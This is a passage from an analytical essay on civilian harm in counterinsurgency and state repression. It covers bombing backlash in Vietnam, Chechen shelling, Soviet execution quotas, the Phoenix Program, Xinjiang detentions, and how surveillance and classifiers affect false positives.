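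The paper also compares hamlets on either side of a military boundary. The US Army commanded one side and relied on heavy firepower, while the Marine Corps commanded the other and put more effort into small patrols, schools and clinics. The Viet Cong attacked hamlets less on the Marine side, and people there were 16 points more likely to say they liked Americans. This suggests that the army had a less destructive option that worked at least as well, but the evidence is weaker than the rounding comparison because the two services also differed in other ways, such as how they rotated officers.

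### Other evidence from Vietnam and Iraq

Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas (2011), in *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War*, had already found a backlash using a different method. For more than 10,000 hamlets, they had data on who was in control in July and December 1969, before planners had the new scores, and on whether American aircraft bombed within two kilometres in September. Of the hamlets that the Viet Cong fully controlled in July, they still fully controlled 74% of the bombed ones in December, compared with 51% of the others.

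One objection is that pilots bombed the hamlets where the Viet Cong were most firmly established. Kocher and colleagues tried to address this in two ways. First, they matched bombed hamlets with unbombed ones that had similar populations, wealth, terrain and earlier control, and found that bombing still favoured the Viet Cong. Second, they used control in July and August to predict which hamlets would be bombed in September, and tested whether the predicted bombing was associated with more Viet Cong control in December. The second method works only if control in July has no influence on control in December beyond what September's rating already captures, which Dell and Querubin think is unlikely.

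The size of the second result is also a reason to doubt it. It implies that one extra bombing mission moved a hamlet about 1.4 steps towards the Viet Cong on a five-step scale. In the simpler analysis, ten missions changed a hamlet's chance of staying under full Viet Cong control by about 12 percentage points. The matching result is easier to believe, though Kocher and colleagues acknowledge that matching can't rule out a cause they didn't measure. They worried most about the activity of ground troops. The two Vietnam studies also rely heavily on the same advisers' questionnaires, so they are not fully independent evidence.

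In both studies the violence fell on whole places. Condra and Shapiro (2012), in *Who Takes the Blame?*, studied civilian deaths in fighting between Coalition forces and insurgents in Iraq, which are closer to individual mistakes. They combined records of 59,245 civilian deaths with weekly counts of insurgent attacks in each of the country's 104 districts between 2004 and 2009. Insurgents attacked the Coalition more in the period after it killed civilians, but their attacks decreased after they killed civilians themselves while attacking the Coalition or the Iraqi government.

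Condra and Shapiro explain both results by what civilians tell the Coalition. Insurgents can operate only if their neighbours don't report them. Civilians punish the Coalition for killing people by telling it less, and punish insurgents for doing so by telling it more. This mechanism could work much faster than recruitment, because a person can stop answering a soldier's questions the day after a shooting without taking the risk of joining a rebellion. If a classifier's data come partly from informants, wrongful killings could make its next list less accurate.

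The reaction varied by area. Insurgents faced no such reaction in Sunni areas, where they were most popular. The paper is inconsistent about ethnically mixed areas. Its abstract reports no reaction against the Coalition there, but its introduction says the relationships were strongest in mixed and highly urban districts. The reaction may also have been brief. Dell and Querubin cite an earlier study by Condra and others that looked at periods of six weeks to six months and found that civilian deaths led to more insurgent violence in Afghanistan but not in Iraq.

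Civilians also tend to be less forgiving of armies than of rebels. Dell and Querubin cite survey research from Afghanistan by Lyall, Blair and Imai, which found that people harmed by the American-backed side became more supportive of the Taliban. Harm by the Taliban did not produce an equal shift the other way. A foreign army that wrongly kills a villager may therefore lose more support than a local insurgent group would.

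### Random shelling in Chechnya

The main evidence against a backlash comes from Chechnya, a region of southern Russia where the army fought separatist and Islamist insurgents. In *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, Lyall (2009) studied 159 Russian artillery strikes on or near towns and villages between 2000 and 2005. The strikes killed at least 265 people.

Most of the fire came from a base that practised "harassment and interdiction", which means shelling at random times, without any sign of enemy movement, to make travel dangerous for insurgents. Lyall attributes the fire from a second base mainly to accidents and drunken soldiers. One Russian commander described men who got drunk, fired a few shells, claimed combat pay and got drunk again. The shelling was terrible for the villagers, but researchers could learn from it because the army was not systematically aiming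 at the most rebellious places.

Lyall paired each village that the Russians shelled with an unshelled village similar in population, poverty, terrain, nearby Russian garrisons and recent violence. The shelled villages averaged 2.11 insurgent attacks in the 90 days before a strike and 1.50 in the 90 days after it. The average in the other villages fell from 2.15 to 2.05. The shelled villages therefore had about 0.51 fewer attacks than if they had followed the same trend as the others, a reduction of 24%. Over all the strikes, this adds up to about 81 fewer attacks, with a 95% confidence interval of 28 to 136.

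Lyall found no evidence that deaths provoked revenge. Strikes that killed people were associated with fewer later attacks. Lyall also checked whether insurgents had moved to neighbouring villages, but attacks fell by about 7% in villages within five kilometres of a shelled village and by 6% in villages near unshelled ones.

It is less clear why the shelling would reduce attacks. Lyall suggests that villagers may have blamed the insurgents for attracting fire and pressed them to stop. But if the shelling was random, stopping local attacks would not have made a village safer, although the villagers may not have known that. A simpler possibility is that the shelling made it too dangerous for fighters to move around, as Russian doctrine intended. Lyall lacked the data on individual insurgents needed to tell these explanations apart.

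In *Random or Retributive?* (2016), Souleimanov and Siroky distinguish random violence from retributive violence, which punishes a community for something its members are thought to have done. They accept that both kinds reduced insurgent activity in the short term in the places the army hit. But they deny that this makes indiscriminate violence effective, arguing that earlier work neglected when and where the response to it comes.

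Lyall's checks address only part of this objection. He found that the first attack after a strike was most likely to come within two weeks, which is evidence against anger building slowly in the shelled villages. But if a man from a shelled village joined a group on the other side of Chechnya and attacked a patrol there five months later, his attack would not appear in the 90-day count or the five-kilometre check. Lyall thinks such cases were rare, because most Chechen groups were organised by village. He also warns against drawing conclusions about the outcome of the war from 90-day results, and says his study can't show whether a gentler approach would have reduced attacks further.

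### Why the results differ

The studies differ in what they measured and for how long, but neither difference explains the disagreement very well. Kocher and colleagues point out that Lyall counted attacks, whereas they measured rebel control. An area with few attacks may be peaceful, or the rebels may control it so completely that they have no one to fight. That is a reasonable concern about Chechnya, but Dell and Querubin later measured both and found that bombing increased attacks as well as rebel control.

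Vietnamese villages reacted to bombing within three months, the same length of time in which Chechen villages became quieter. Dell and Querubin found that average bombing in the quarter immediately after a score came out already lowered a hamlet's probability of belonging to the more secure of two groups by 19 percentage points. The damage to taxes and schools in Vietnam took time to appear, and a 90-day window could miss a backlash that slow.

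The incentive to obey doesn't explain the pattern either. In Vietnam, planners bombed insecure hamlets far more than secure ones, so a hamlet that got rid of the Viet Cong could become much safer. One American leaflet showed a flattened village, with a warning that readers' own villages would look the same if they supported the Viet Cong. In Chechnya, a village that cooperated with the Russians gained no protection from random shells. If people responded only to the difference in risk, bombing in Vietnam should have worked better than shelling in Chechnya, but it worked worse.

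One likely reason is that the risk in Vietnam depended on what the whole hamlet did. A farmer who opposed the Viet Cong could not lower that risk alone, and unarmed villagers could hardly expel armed guerrillas. Similarly, when a classifier flags people by association, a difference between h and f gives them a reason to obey only if they can change which group the state puts them in.

#### Rivals who can protect people

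The kind of rebel group may matter more. The Viet Cong had a national party organisation and support from North Vietnam. They could offer an angry or frightened villager some protection and a role in a large movement, and they didn't depend on any one village's goodwill. Kocher and colleagues suggest that the Chechen groups, being small and local, were more exposed to pressure from their neighbours. Lyall likewise expects weak groups without outside support to be the most likely to stop fighting when civilians ask them to.

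The Chechen insurgents were also losing. By Lyall's figures, their numbers fell from at least 10,000 at the start of the war to between 500 and 750 active fighters in 2005, while nearly 80,000 Russian soldiers occupied an area the size of New Jersey. A Chechen who wanted revenge had little chance of finding a group that could keep him alive. People wrongly flagged by a classifier may also be just as angry but much less likely to resist if no rival to the state can shelter them.

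#### Small territories and extreme violence

Alexander Downes, a political scientist who studies attacks on civilians in war, questions whether indiscriminate violence always fails. Kocher and colleagues note that he lists several wars, some of them against guerrillas, in which the side that victimised civilians won. That doesn't show that the violence helped, since a strong army can win despite its mistakes. But Downes also argues, in Condra and Shapiro's summary, that indiscriminate violence sometimes works because it can frighten civilians into submission or eliminate them on a large scale. One of his cases is the Boer War in South Africa, where the British held civilians in concentration camps.

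A small territory makes both routes easier. An army can surround a small population, watch it and cut it off from help, whereas rebels in a large country can retreat to places the army doesn't control. In the elimination model, each innocent victim may still create as many new enemies, but fewer of those enemies get the chance to fight. If this is right, the risk of backlash protects innocent people least where the state's control is already tightest.

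The evidence for these explanations is suggestive at best. Vietnam and Chechnya differed in the rebels' organisation, the size of the territory, the amount of firepower and much else, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered. The Vietnam result comes from a more convincing design than the others. But because it describes a foreign power bombing villages to support a weak government, it is a good guide to similar wars but a poor one to a police state with no armed rival.

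### Who notices the backlash and who pays for it

Even where researchers can prove a backlash, it limits errors only if commanders notice it and are harmed by it. In Vietnam, the scoring system made the problem worse. Bombing reduced a hamlet's security, which lowered its next score and made further bombing more likely. The computer could not distinguish hamlets made insecure by American bombs from those that had become insecure for other reasons. A modern classifier could go wrong in the same way if it is trained on data changed by strikes based on its output.

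Like researchers, commanders had trouble telling whether bombing created more guerrillas, and they had less time and fewer tools to find out. They could see that bombed hamlets were full of guerrillas, but they had also chosen to bomb the hamlets where guerrillas were. Dell and Querubin needed decades-old tapes and a reconstruction of the algorithm to separate the effect of the bombing from the choice of targets. The army preferred to measure success by enemy dead and ammunition fired, and the air force by flights and tons of bombs. None of these measures would get worse if the bombing was creating new enemies. According to Dell and Querubin, when firepower failed to end the war quickly, the military establishment argued that it hadn't used enough.

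Officials can also have domestic political reasons to continue. McGeorge Bundy, President Johnson's national security adviser, recommended bombing even if it failed, because it would weaken the accusation that the administration hadn't done everything it could. Johnson could face punishment from American voters for losing Vietnam, but not from the villagers whose relatives the bombs killed. A visible effort therefore had political value for him even if it made the war harder to win.

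Commanders sometimes try to reduce civilian casualties because they fear a backlash. In January 2009 Robert Gates, the US defence secretary, told Congress that civilian casualties were doing "enormous harm" in Afghanistan, and General Stanley McChrystal made reducing them a major part of his strategy there. Gates said he worried that Afghans would come to see the Americans as part of the problem. The victims did not need a vote to influence either man, but both men had to believe in the backlash and expect it to damage a war for which they were responsible.

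When bombing backfires, the harm can also fall on an ally's soldiers. Dell and Querubin found that more South Vietnamese soldiers died near heavily bombed hamlets, although the estimate is imprecise. They found no increase in American deaths.

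## Internal records of quotas and suspect lists

Security agencies count suspects much as the American military in Vietnam counted bombs and bodies. Their internal files, where these have come to light, show that officials often set a number of people to seize but seldom set an acceptable error rate. The number of innocent people seized then depended on how many real targets officers could find.

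### A plan for executions

On 3 July 1937 Joseph Stalin telegraphed regional officials across the Soviet Union and gave them five days to report how many people they proposed to shoot and how many to deport. Gregory's *The Great Terror* describes the card indexes they could use, which listed people with criminal records, people expelled from the Communist Party and people who had lost the right to vote. The first estimates therefore probably reflected who was on file more than who was plotting anything.

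Nikolai Ezhov, head of the secret police (the NKVD), turned the estimates into Order 00447 on 30 July. The order gave each region one limit for the "first category" of enemies, whom the police were to shoot, and another for the second, who were to get eight to ten years in a camp or prison. The limits totaled 75,950 executions and 193,000 prison terms in four months. Gregory calculates that this meant 883 executions and 2,240 prison sentences every working day.

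*NKVD Order No. 00447 (English Translation)* (trans. Orton, 2023) calls these figures provisional. It allows regional chiefs to go below them but not to exceed them on their own authority, and any chief who needs a higher figure must send Ezhov a request with reasons. According to Gregory, however, regional leaders concluded that not asking for more would look like "bureaucratic inertia", or even like the act of a class enemy.

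Officials in Omsk, in western Siberia, asked for a higher quota on 1 August 1937, four days before the operation was due to start. NeMoskva (2025) reports that the official in charge there already had more than 3,000 people under arrest and boasted of a "Stakhanovite" pace, a reference to the miner Soviet propaganda celebrated for beating his quota. Requests were still arriving a year later, when the Belorussian NKVD asked for another 2,000 executions and 3,000 arrests in a July 1938 telegram held in the Bukovsky Archive (2017).

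Gregory and colleagues reproduce a tally of what happened to the limits:

| | Executions | Prison terms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original limits, July 1937 | 75,950 | 193,000 | 268,950 |
| Increases approved by the Politburo | 150,500 | 33,250 | 183,750 |
| Increases approved by the NKVD alone | 129,655 | 170,960 | 300,615 |
| All approved sentences | 356,105 | 397,210 | 753,315 |
| Sentences recorded | 386,798 | 380,599 | 767,397 |

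The recorded sentences exceed the approved total by only 2%. The police kept very close to their number, but the number had almost tripled, and the NKVD had approved most of the increase itself. (Gregory's chapter says that the state shot 681,000 people under this order. That is close to the 687,000 that Gregory and colleagues give for all the operations of these years together, so the lower figure in the table is probably the right one for Order 00447.)

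Soviet factory managers, by contrast, lobbied for low targets. The difference probably arose because a steelworks can't meet its plan without making steel, whereas a police office can meet a plan for enemies by arresting anybody. The law accepted a confession in place of evidence, and officers obtained confessions by torture. An innocent person therefore counted towards the plan as much as a guilty one and was much easier to find. One officer in a small Siberian town complained that he could process only three cases a day, yet he submitted 260 cases for execution in under two weeks. His superiors approved most of them.

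The order provided for human review. A panel of three, called a troika and headed by an NKVD officer, had to confirm each sentence, but it never saw the accused. On 9 October 1937 the Leningrad troika sentenced 658 people to death. Even if it had sat for all 24 hours, it would have had about two minutes for each case. By 1938 some files contained only a name, an address, an occupation, a one-line charge and the sentence.

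Soviet leaders were unusually frank about error. Gregory and colleagues quote Stalin as saying that the goal is achieved even if only 5% of those killed are truly enemies, which means accepting that 95% of flags are wrong. Ezhov told his officers it was better for ten innocent people to suffer than for one spy to get away. Under the earlier formula, someone who holds that view and can act without using any resources should act against anyone more than about 9% likely to be guilty. These statements were slogans, however, and Gregory and colleagues found no overall statistics on how many innocent people the troikas convicted.

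### When the centre refused to raise the number

In 1930, during the campaign against the kulaks, Moscow had by contrast refused to raise its limits. It allowed 60,000 executions and camp sentences and the deportation of about 150,000 families. When the Urals and other regions asked for more, the party's Central Committee demanded "exact execution" of its decision. By May the police had imprisoned or shot about 65,000 people. They had deported fewer than 100,000 families, mainly because transport and resettlement were expensive.

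Moscow also objected to mistakes about who was a kulak. In February 1930 the Politburo warned regions to stop seizing the property of middle peasants, since this would make it harder to collectivise agriculture. In March it complained that some regions had treated 15% of households as kulaks, when the national goal was 3–5%. The police examined tax records when a family claimed to be too poor to be kulaks. About a third of the people arrested in 1930 were imprisoned or executed, compared with 85% in 1937. During the later campaign, relatives sent the state prosecutor 50,000 to 60,000 letters of complaint a month, and the government set up no commission to investigate them.

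Peasants couldn't vote Stalin out in either year, but in 1930 they had something like a political voice. He needed the middle peasants to join and work on the new collective farms, and 2.5 million rural people took part in mass protests. Stalin was also weaker in 1930, when the Politburo still sometimes overruled him. The files don't show how much each explanation mattered, but the Politburo gave the harm to collectivisation as the reason for its warning.

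The "national operations" against ethnic minorities had no quotas or central limits, but they still produced huge numbers of innocent victims. Gregory and colleagues count 247,175 executions and 96,556 prison terms. The police executed 72% of the people they sentenced in these operations, compared with about half under Order 00447. Officers didn't need a quota because they could treat membership of the group as proof of guilt.

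### Who took the blame

Stalin ended the mass operations with a single decree in November 1938, which suggests that he could have done so earlier. He then blamed the "excesses" on the NKVD, which was easier because it had added 300,615 sentences without the Politburo. Ezhov told his interrogators that he had kept Stalin informed throughout, but his deputy, Mikhail Frinovsky, told them that Ezhov had deceived the party. The state shot Ezhov in February 1940. By Gregory's account, it arrested only 937 NKVD employees when the search for scapegoats began, and punished them more for their ties to disgraced superiors than for what they had done.

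Historians still disagree about how far the regions drove the killing. *Regional influences on the formulation and implementation of NKVD Order 00447* describes a "dynamic process of interaction" in which the regions played a significant part in choosing the target groups and setting the limits. Gregory and colleagues assume that Stalin encouraged his subordinates to ask for more, though they say the point needs further study. A telegram requesting 2,000 more executions is good evidence of what a regional office wanted Moscow to read, but historians can't tell from it whether the office acted from zeal, from fear or on a hint from Moscow.

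The files are an even worse guide to who was guilty, since they are full of confessions to plots that never existed. Researchers can sometimes test the charges without the confessions, as Zakharov and Sonin (2025) did in *The Anatomy of the Great Terror* for more than 1,800 senior Red Army officers, almost half of whom the state executed. They reasoned that a purge aimed at a real conspiracy should follow the ties between commanders and the people they had served with. But an officer's risk depended little on whether his superior or subordinate had been purged, and many former subordinates of Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky, one of the most senior commanders accused of treason, were left alone. Zakharov and Sonin conclude that Stalin was guarding against a possible coup rather than responding to an actual one.

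The state released at least 117 of these officers without convicting them, and at least 95 went back to military service. Generals are hard to replace, which may be why the state corrected some of these mistakes but ignored the letters about ordinary prisoners.

### The Phoenix Program's scorecard

The United States and South Vietnam created the Phoenix Program in 1968 to pool intelligence on the Viet Cong "infrastructure", the American term for its civilian organisers, such as tax collectors, recruiters and village officials. *Understanding Civil War Violence through Military Intelligence* (Douglass, 2015) analyses the programme's surviving database, which covers 73,712 suspects between July 1970 and December 1972. It lists 15,438 as killed, 22,215 as captured and 12,103 as defectors, and the programme counted all three groups as "neutralizations". The remaining third were still at large.

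Phoenix had quotas too, although the evidence for them is thinner than for the Soviet ones. Citizendium's online encyclopaedia article *Phoenix Program* says higher commands set quotas for killings and captures and treated the number of neutralizations as a sign that the programme was working. The CIA's declassified paper *Can We 'Neutralize' the VCI?* describes Phoenix as in one sense a "passive statistical operation" that counted neutralizations by every agency in the country.

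A scorecard like that rewards a unit for calling its victims cadre. *Vietnam's Kill-Capture Raids* (2011) quotes a history of the war which found that allied forces reported many people outside the infrastructure as members and gave false ranks to many actual members. Defectors could also distort the count, because some guerrillas surrendered for the reward, went home, and surrendered again in another province under a new name.

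Many people were labelled as cadre only after they had been killed. By Douglass's figures, roughly 40% of those killed had not been on a blacklist. Only about a third of the people killed or captured were the specific target of an operation. Soldiers, militia or police came across the rest in raids, ambushes and sweeps, although many of them were already on a blacklist. If a unit killed an innocent person who was on no list and then reported them as cadre, that person is an unusual false positive, because no classifier or analyst had flagged them before the state acted.

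#### Grades of evidence and a mistaken estimate

Phoenix graded suspects in several ways. Class A covered party members and people in leadership or command roles, while class B covered trained volunteers in lesser roles. Blacklists ranked some suspects as "most wanted". From 1971 the database also recorded whether a suspect was "confirmed", which required three independent sources or one irrefutable source.

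Kalyvas and Kocher (2007), in *How "Free" Is Free Riding in Civil Wars?*, used the last of these grades to estimate how many victims were innocent. They started from the finding that about 6% of confirmed suspects had been killed or captured, compared with 53% of unconfirmed ones. They argued that real Viet Cong had an organisation to hide them, while innocent people slept at home and made no attempt to escape.

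They compared the odds of being killed or captured with the odds of staying at large. The odds were 26 times higher for unconfirmed suspects, and they assumed that the odds of being innocent were also 26 times higher in that group. With a few further assumptions, this implied that Phoenix had killed or captured at least 38 innocent people for every real Viet Cong agent. For killings alone, the most favourable solution was 4.7 innocent people for each agent.

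Douglass found that these results come from a quirk in how the data were stored. Clerks used one form for suspects who were still at large and another for people who had already been killed or captured or had defected to the government. The second form didn't record whether a suspect had been confirmed. The original computer stored that field as a 1 or a 0, and a later conversion turned every 0 into "No". As a result, all 48,074 people entered on the second form appear as unconfirmed, however strong the evidence against them was. Unconfirmed suspects seem to have been caught far more often because most of them were listed as unconfirmed only after they had been caught.

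Kalyvas and Kocher noticed that the files gave a current address for nearly 64% of confirmed suspects but for fewer than 1% of unconfirmed ones, and concluded that Phoenix had put more effort into the confirmed group. Douglass's finding suggests that the addresses were missing because the second form usually didn't include one. Kalyvas and Kocher had also considered whether confirmation might take time, so that only suspects who survived long enough were confirmed, and found little sign of that. But they didn't know about the two forms. The ratio of 38 to one should be dropped. Even with clean data, it would have rested on the bold assumption that a difference in who got caught translates directly into a difference in who was innocent.

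#### What is left of the evidence

Dropping the estimate doesn't show that Phoenix was accurate. Douglass concludes that the government pursued many suspects with verifiable links to the Viet Cong, but most of the people it neutralized mattered little. Half were class B, and only about a fifth worked at district level or higher. CIA officials knew this at the time. Their paper calls the targeting "somewhat disappointing", and the CIA's *Comments on the 6 October 1969 Paper Entitled 'The Phoenix Program'* discusses the predominance of low-level suspects.

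Low rank doesn't make a member innocent, and any large organisation has more junior members than leaders. But the files include 2,654 people listed under the Liberation Women's Association and 2,230 under the Liberation Farmers' Association, both mass organisations. Whether a woman who helped run such a group in her village was a legitimate target depends on the definition.

The means of identification were also weak. Informers, agents or suspects' own confessions supplied the identification in 56% of neutralizations. Kalyvas and Kocher cite an American adviser's story about an informant who wiped out three generations of family debt by reporting the creditors as Viet Cong. Requiring three independent sources would offer some protection against such false reports, unless all three had the same reason to lie, such as a debt to the same person.

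The files also show that the programme recorded tens of thousands of suspects but missed To Van Xiem, a party member of twenty years' standing. He joined the communist movement in 1950, came south in 1966 with 56 other political organisers and worked in the Mekong Delta until he defected in March 1971. He was not on any blacklist. His interrogation report gave details of 52 other people.

In a briefing pack for one of its officials, the CIA flatly denied that Phoenix was an assassination programme designed to murder innocent civilians. The database partly supports this, because it records more captures than killings. But the denial is about the programme's design, and a quota can get innocent people killed without anyone intending it. RAND's *The Phoenix Program and Contemporary Counterinsurgency* places the truth somewhere between the claims of the programme's critics and defenders, and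 judges that the programme did the United States substantial political harm.

### Flags and camps in Xinjiang

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform, the police data system in Xinjiang, automates some of the work once done by hand with Soviet card indexes and Phoenix blacklists. It combines records from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits, and sends officers the names of people to investigate. Human Rights Watch reverse engineered the officers' phone app for a 2019 report and found that it directed attention to people who used too much electricity, kept away from their neighbours or avoided using their front door.

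A leaked bulletin covers one week of June 2017 in the south of the region, where most people are Uyghurs, a mainly Muslim minority. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published it in November 2019. That week the platform flagged about 24,000 people. Officials sent more than 15,000 of them to camps and placed about 700 in criminal detention. These figures measure how often officials acted on a flag, not how often the flag was correct. The small number of criminal cases suggests that the police had little evidence of a crime against most of the people sent to camps.

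Another leaked file, from Aksu prefecture, comes closer to showing who was innocent because it includes reasons for detention. It names more than 2,000 people whom the authorities detained between 2016 and 2018 after the platform flagged them. One woman's entry cites four calls from a foreign number. Human Rights Watch rang the number and found that it was her sister's. The organisation concluded in 2020 that the authorities had detained the vast majority of people on the list for everyday, lawful behaviour. Outsiders can check that judgement against the stated reasons, which they couldn't do with only a count. But the list covers only detainees, so it can't give a false positive rate for the population, and officials may have had grounds they didn't write down. Both leaks are also too old to show how the platform works today.

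The Chinese government says the camps were vocational training centres, run lawfully to prevent terrorism and extremism, and that everyone in them had "graduated" by December 2019. Its embassy in London called the leaked documents a fabrication. If the purpose was prevention, a person could belong in a centre just for seeming open to extremism, without having committed a crime. Almost anyone the platform picked out could fit that description, so the state's own records would show few errors even if it had detained many harmless people.

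## Whether digital surveillance makes repression more selective

Stalin's police and the Phoenix Program relied on card indexes, confessions and informers. A modern state can read messages, track phones and match faces, so it might be able to target fewer innocent people.

Digital surveillance can reduce the share of innocent people among those punished while increasing their number. Suppose a police force arrests 100 people a year, half of them innocent. It then buys software that cuts the innocent share to 30% but also identifies more suspects, so the force arrests 200 people. Its arrests are now more selective, but the number of innocent people arrested has risen from 50 to 60. If arrests double, the innocent share has to halve to keep that number the same.

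### Internet access and killings in Syria

During the Syrian civil war, the government could cut off internet access in some areas and leave it on in others. Gohdes (2020) argues in *Repression Technology* that cutting access makes it harder for the opposition to organise, but also leaves the security services with fewer messages to intercept and less idea of whom to look for. Gohdes sorted records of killings into targeted and untargeted, and compared them with the level of internet access in each area over time.

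Where people had more internet access, more of the killings were targeted. In early figures from Gohdes (2014), one in four killings was targeted in governorates (provinces) with full access, compared with fewer than one in ten in those with none. Gohdes expects surveillance to matter most in areas the regime doesn't fully control. That fits Kalyvas's account, since intercepted messages can partly replace the informants an army lacks there.

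In the early figures, three quarters of the killings were untargeted even with full access. Because the figures are shares, they don't show whether the government killed fewer bystanders in connected areas. A targeted victim also isn't necessarily guilty. If soldiers misread a message and shoot the wrong man, the killing is both targeted and a false positive. A shell fired blindly may also hit a rebel.

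It is also unclear how much of the difference surveillance caused. Gohdes's 2014 slides describe internet control as a strategic part of a larger campaign of repression. If commanders cut a town's internet connection because they were about to shell it, they would have shelled it however good their intelligence was.

### Police databases and cameras in China

Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, studied how better information affects the number of arrests. Xu's case is the Golden Shield Project, a Chinese police system that began with population databases, internet monitoring and identity scanners in places such as hotels and railway stations. When a blacklisted petitioner (someone who takes complaints to higher authorities) books a ticket to Beijing, the system alerts the local police, who send officers to stop the trip.

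A later phase added street cameras. The government piloted them in about 660 of China's roughly 2,900 counties and urban districts, in three waves completed in 2008, 2010 and 2012. Xu compared changes in political detentions in the pilot counties with changes elsewhere, using 4,531 detentions from a database kept by a US congressional commission. Before the last and largest wave, the trends in the two groups were almost identical. Afterwards, the cameras added about 0.1 detentions per county per year, compared with an average of 0.13. That is roughly 60 extra detentions a year across all the pilot counties, although the database is incomplete.

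Xu attributes the increase to rulers' ability to identify their serious opponents. Rulers who can't do this buy general goodwill with welfare and public services, which reach everyone. Once they can, locking up the radicals is cheaper. Local budgets fit this explanation. In places that had completed the first phase of the Golden Shield by 2005, spending on police and courts rose by an extra 4–12%, while spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly than elsewhere. Gregory and colleagues similarly predicted, using their elimination model, that a dictator with more accurate police would find repression more attractive.

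The study doesn't measure how many of the detentions were mistakes. But detentions nearly doubled, so the number of mistaken detentions rose unless the share of mistakes fell by almost half. By another standard, all these prisoners were innocent, since the commission lists people whom China detained for noncriminal reasons. They were correct targets only if one accepts the government's view that organising a protest makes someone an enemy.

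Xu considers whether surveillance simply widened that definition, for example by making a person's browsing history look suspicious. Most of the prisoners arrested for online activity had used the internet to mobilise people against the regime, and the result holds when internet-related arrests, about 11% of the total, are excluded. This is partly reassuring, but the data may undercount misidentified people, because human rights groups, which supply many of the names, are probably more likely to hear about a known activist than about a passer-by whom a camera misidentified.

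The difference between pilot counties and the rest had disappeared by 2017. The police may have already arrested most of the dissidents they could find, or dissidents may have learned to hide. Xu's data aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

#### Facial recognition and protest

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined Chinese government contracts with news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 to test whether facial recognition prevents unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity typically varies), police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

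Places with more unrest buy more facial recognition, so a simple comparison between places would be misleading. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather. When there is unrest elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder and rain help predict whether a given place has unrest too. They tested whether the same weather led to less unrest where the police had already bought more facial recognition. A stock one standard deviation larger reduced the weather's effect on unrest by about a quarter, and a larger combined stock of facial recognition and cameras reduced it by at least half. Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect, so the explanation probably isn't just that some local governments were better run. However, the estimate for facial recognition alone is fairly imprecise, and in the simplest version of the analysis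 it is significant only at the 10% level.

A drop in unrest is a poor measure of how accurately a state targets people. Fewer protests could mean fewer innocent victims, since police who break up a crowd often seize bystanders. But unrest would also fall if people were too frightened to go out, and a wrongful arrest may frighten the neighbours as much as a justified one.

After buying facial recognition, police departments also hired fewer officers, and more of the new recruits went to desk jobs. This makes it less expensive to act on a flag. It may also leave fewer patrol officers who would know that a flagged person is harmless.

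### The calibration dilemma

In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) doubt that surveillance can give dictators the precise control that Xu's theory describes. They argue that a state punishes many innocent people and provokes a backlash if it sets the threshold low, but misses real opponents if it sets it high. They call this "the autocrat's calibration dilemma" and expect governments to tighten control at sensitive moments and then abruptly loosen it, a pattern they call "threshold whiplash".

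They argue that better software won't solve the problem. Active dissidents are so rare that even a very accurate system mostly flags innocent people. Officials can either ignore the alerts, which makes the system useless, or investigate them, which takes up officers' time and angers the public. Having a person check every alert prevents some mistakes but creates a backlog, so the state loses the speed that the software was meant to provide.

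People also change their behaviour once they know what the system looks for. They wear masks, use coded language or leave their phones at home, so past data becomes a poor guide to current opponents. Local officials adjust the numbers to please their superiors, hiding trouble when the leadership demands stability and exaggerating threats when it demands vigilance. The companies that sell the systems also have reasons to overstate how well they work.

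This can be reconciled with the Chinese studies. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at confirming the identity of someone the state already suspects, but they think it is much worse at picking unknown opponents out of millions of ordinary citizens. The petitioner whom the police stopped on the way to Beijing was already on a blacklist, and facial recognition can help the police identify people they have filmed at a protest. Surveillance could therefore make it much easier to pursue known opponents, even if it is bad at predicting who will become one.

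The claim that no amount of computing power can change the arithmetic of rare events is too strong. In the example given for it, a system that is 99% accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, and wrongly flags about 10,000. At 99.99% accuracy it would wrongly flag about 100, few enough for a city's police to check by hand. The trade-off would remain, but it would matter much less. The better argument against relying on such improvements is that the system may never become that accurate, because people adapt and officials distort the data.

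Some of the evidence Anastasopoulos and Lian use is also indirect. China's internet regulator has required large platforms to file details of their recommendation algorithms since March 2022, and Anastasopoulos and Lian see these filings as a record of the struggle over how much error to tolerate. But the filings concern what platforms show users, and the police don't use them to set the score at which they arrest someone.

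Anastasopoulos and Lian's example from Iran shows that a surveillance system can fail without bringing down the regime. The government installed cameras to catch women who broke the compulsory hijab rules, but women kept defying them, and in January 2026 millions of people protested across all 31 provinces. By their account, when selective control failed, the regime survived by turning to indiscriminate violence, using live ammunition and foreign militias, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

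### Training software on a frightened public

Repression can make the classifier less accurate. People who fear punishment stop saying what they think, so software trained on their words has few examples of what it is supposed to find. Yang's *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* calls this the "authoritarian data problem".

*Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (Farrell 2023) describes an experiment in which Yang tested the idea. Yang used 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and a Chinese social media company's model that scores how politically sensitive a post is. The model became less accurate as repression increased, especially during political crises, when people begin to say things they had previously kept to themselves. Adding more censored posts to the training data barely helped, but adding posts that Chinese speakers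 had written on Twitter, beyond the reach of Chinese censors, improved accuracy significantly.

Censorship also affects the reference works that language software learns from. Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, trained one set of word associations on Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese online encyclopaedia, and another on the Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China regularly blocks. The two sets linked very different adjectives to democracy, collective action and Chinese historical events. Software built on such associations can inherit these differences.

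Poor data most obviously causes false negatives, because the model misses dangerous posts unlike any in its training data. A censor determined to catch them can lower the threshold, but then the model also flags more harmless posts. The same could happen with software that picks out people to arrest, although Yang didn't test that. Fear probably distorts camera data less than posts, because it is easier to avoid writing a slogan than to avoid walking past a camera.

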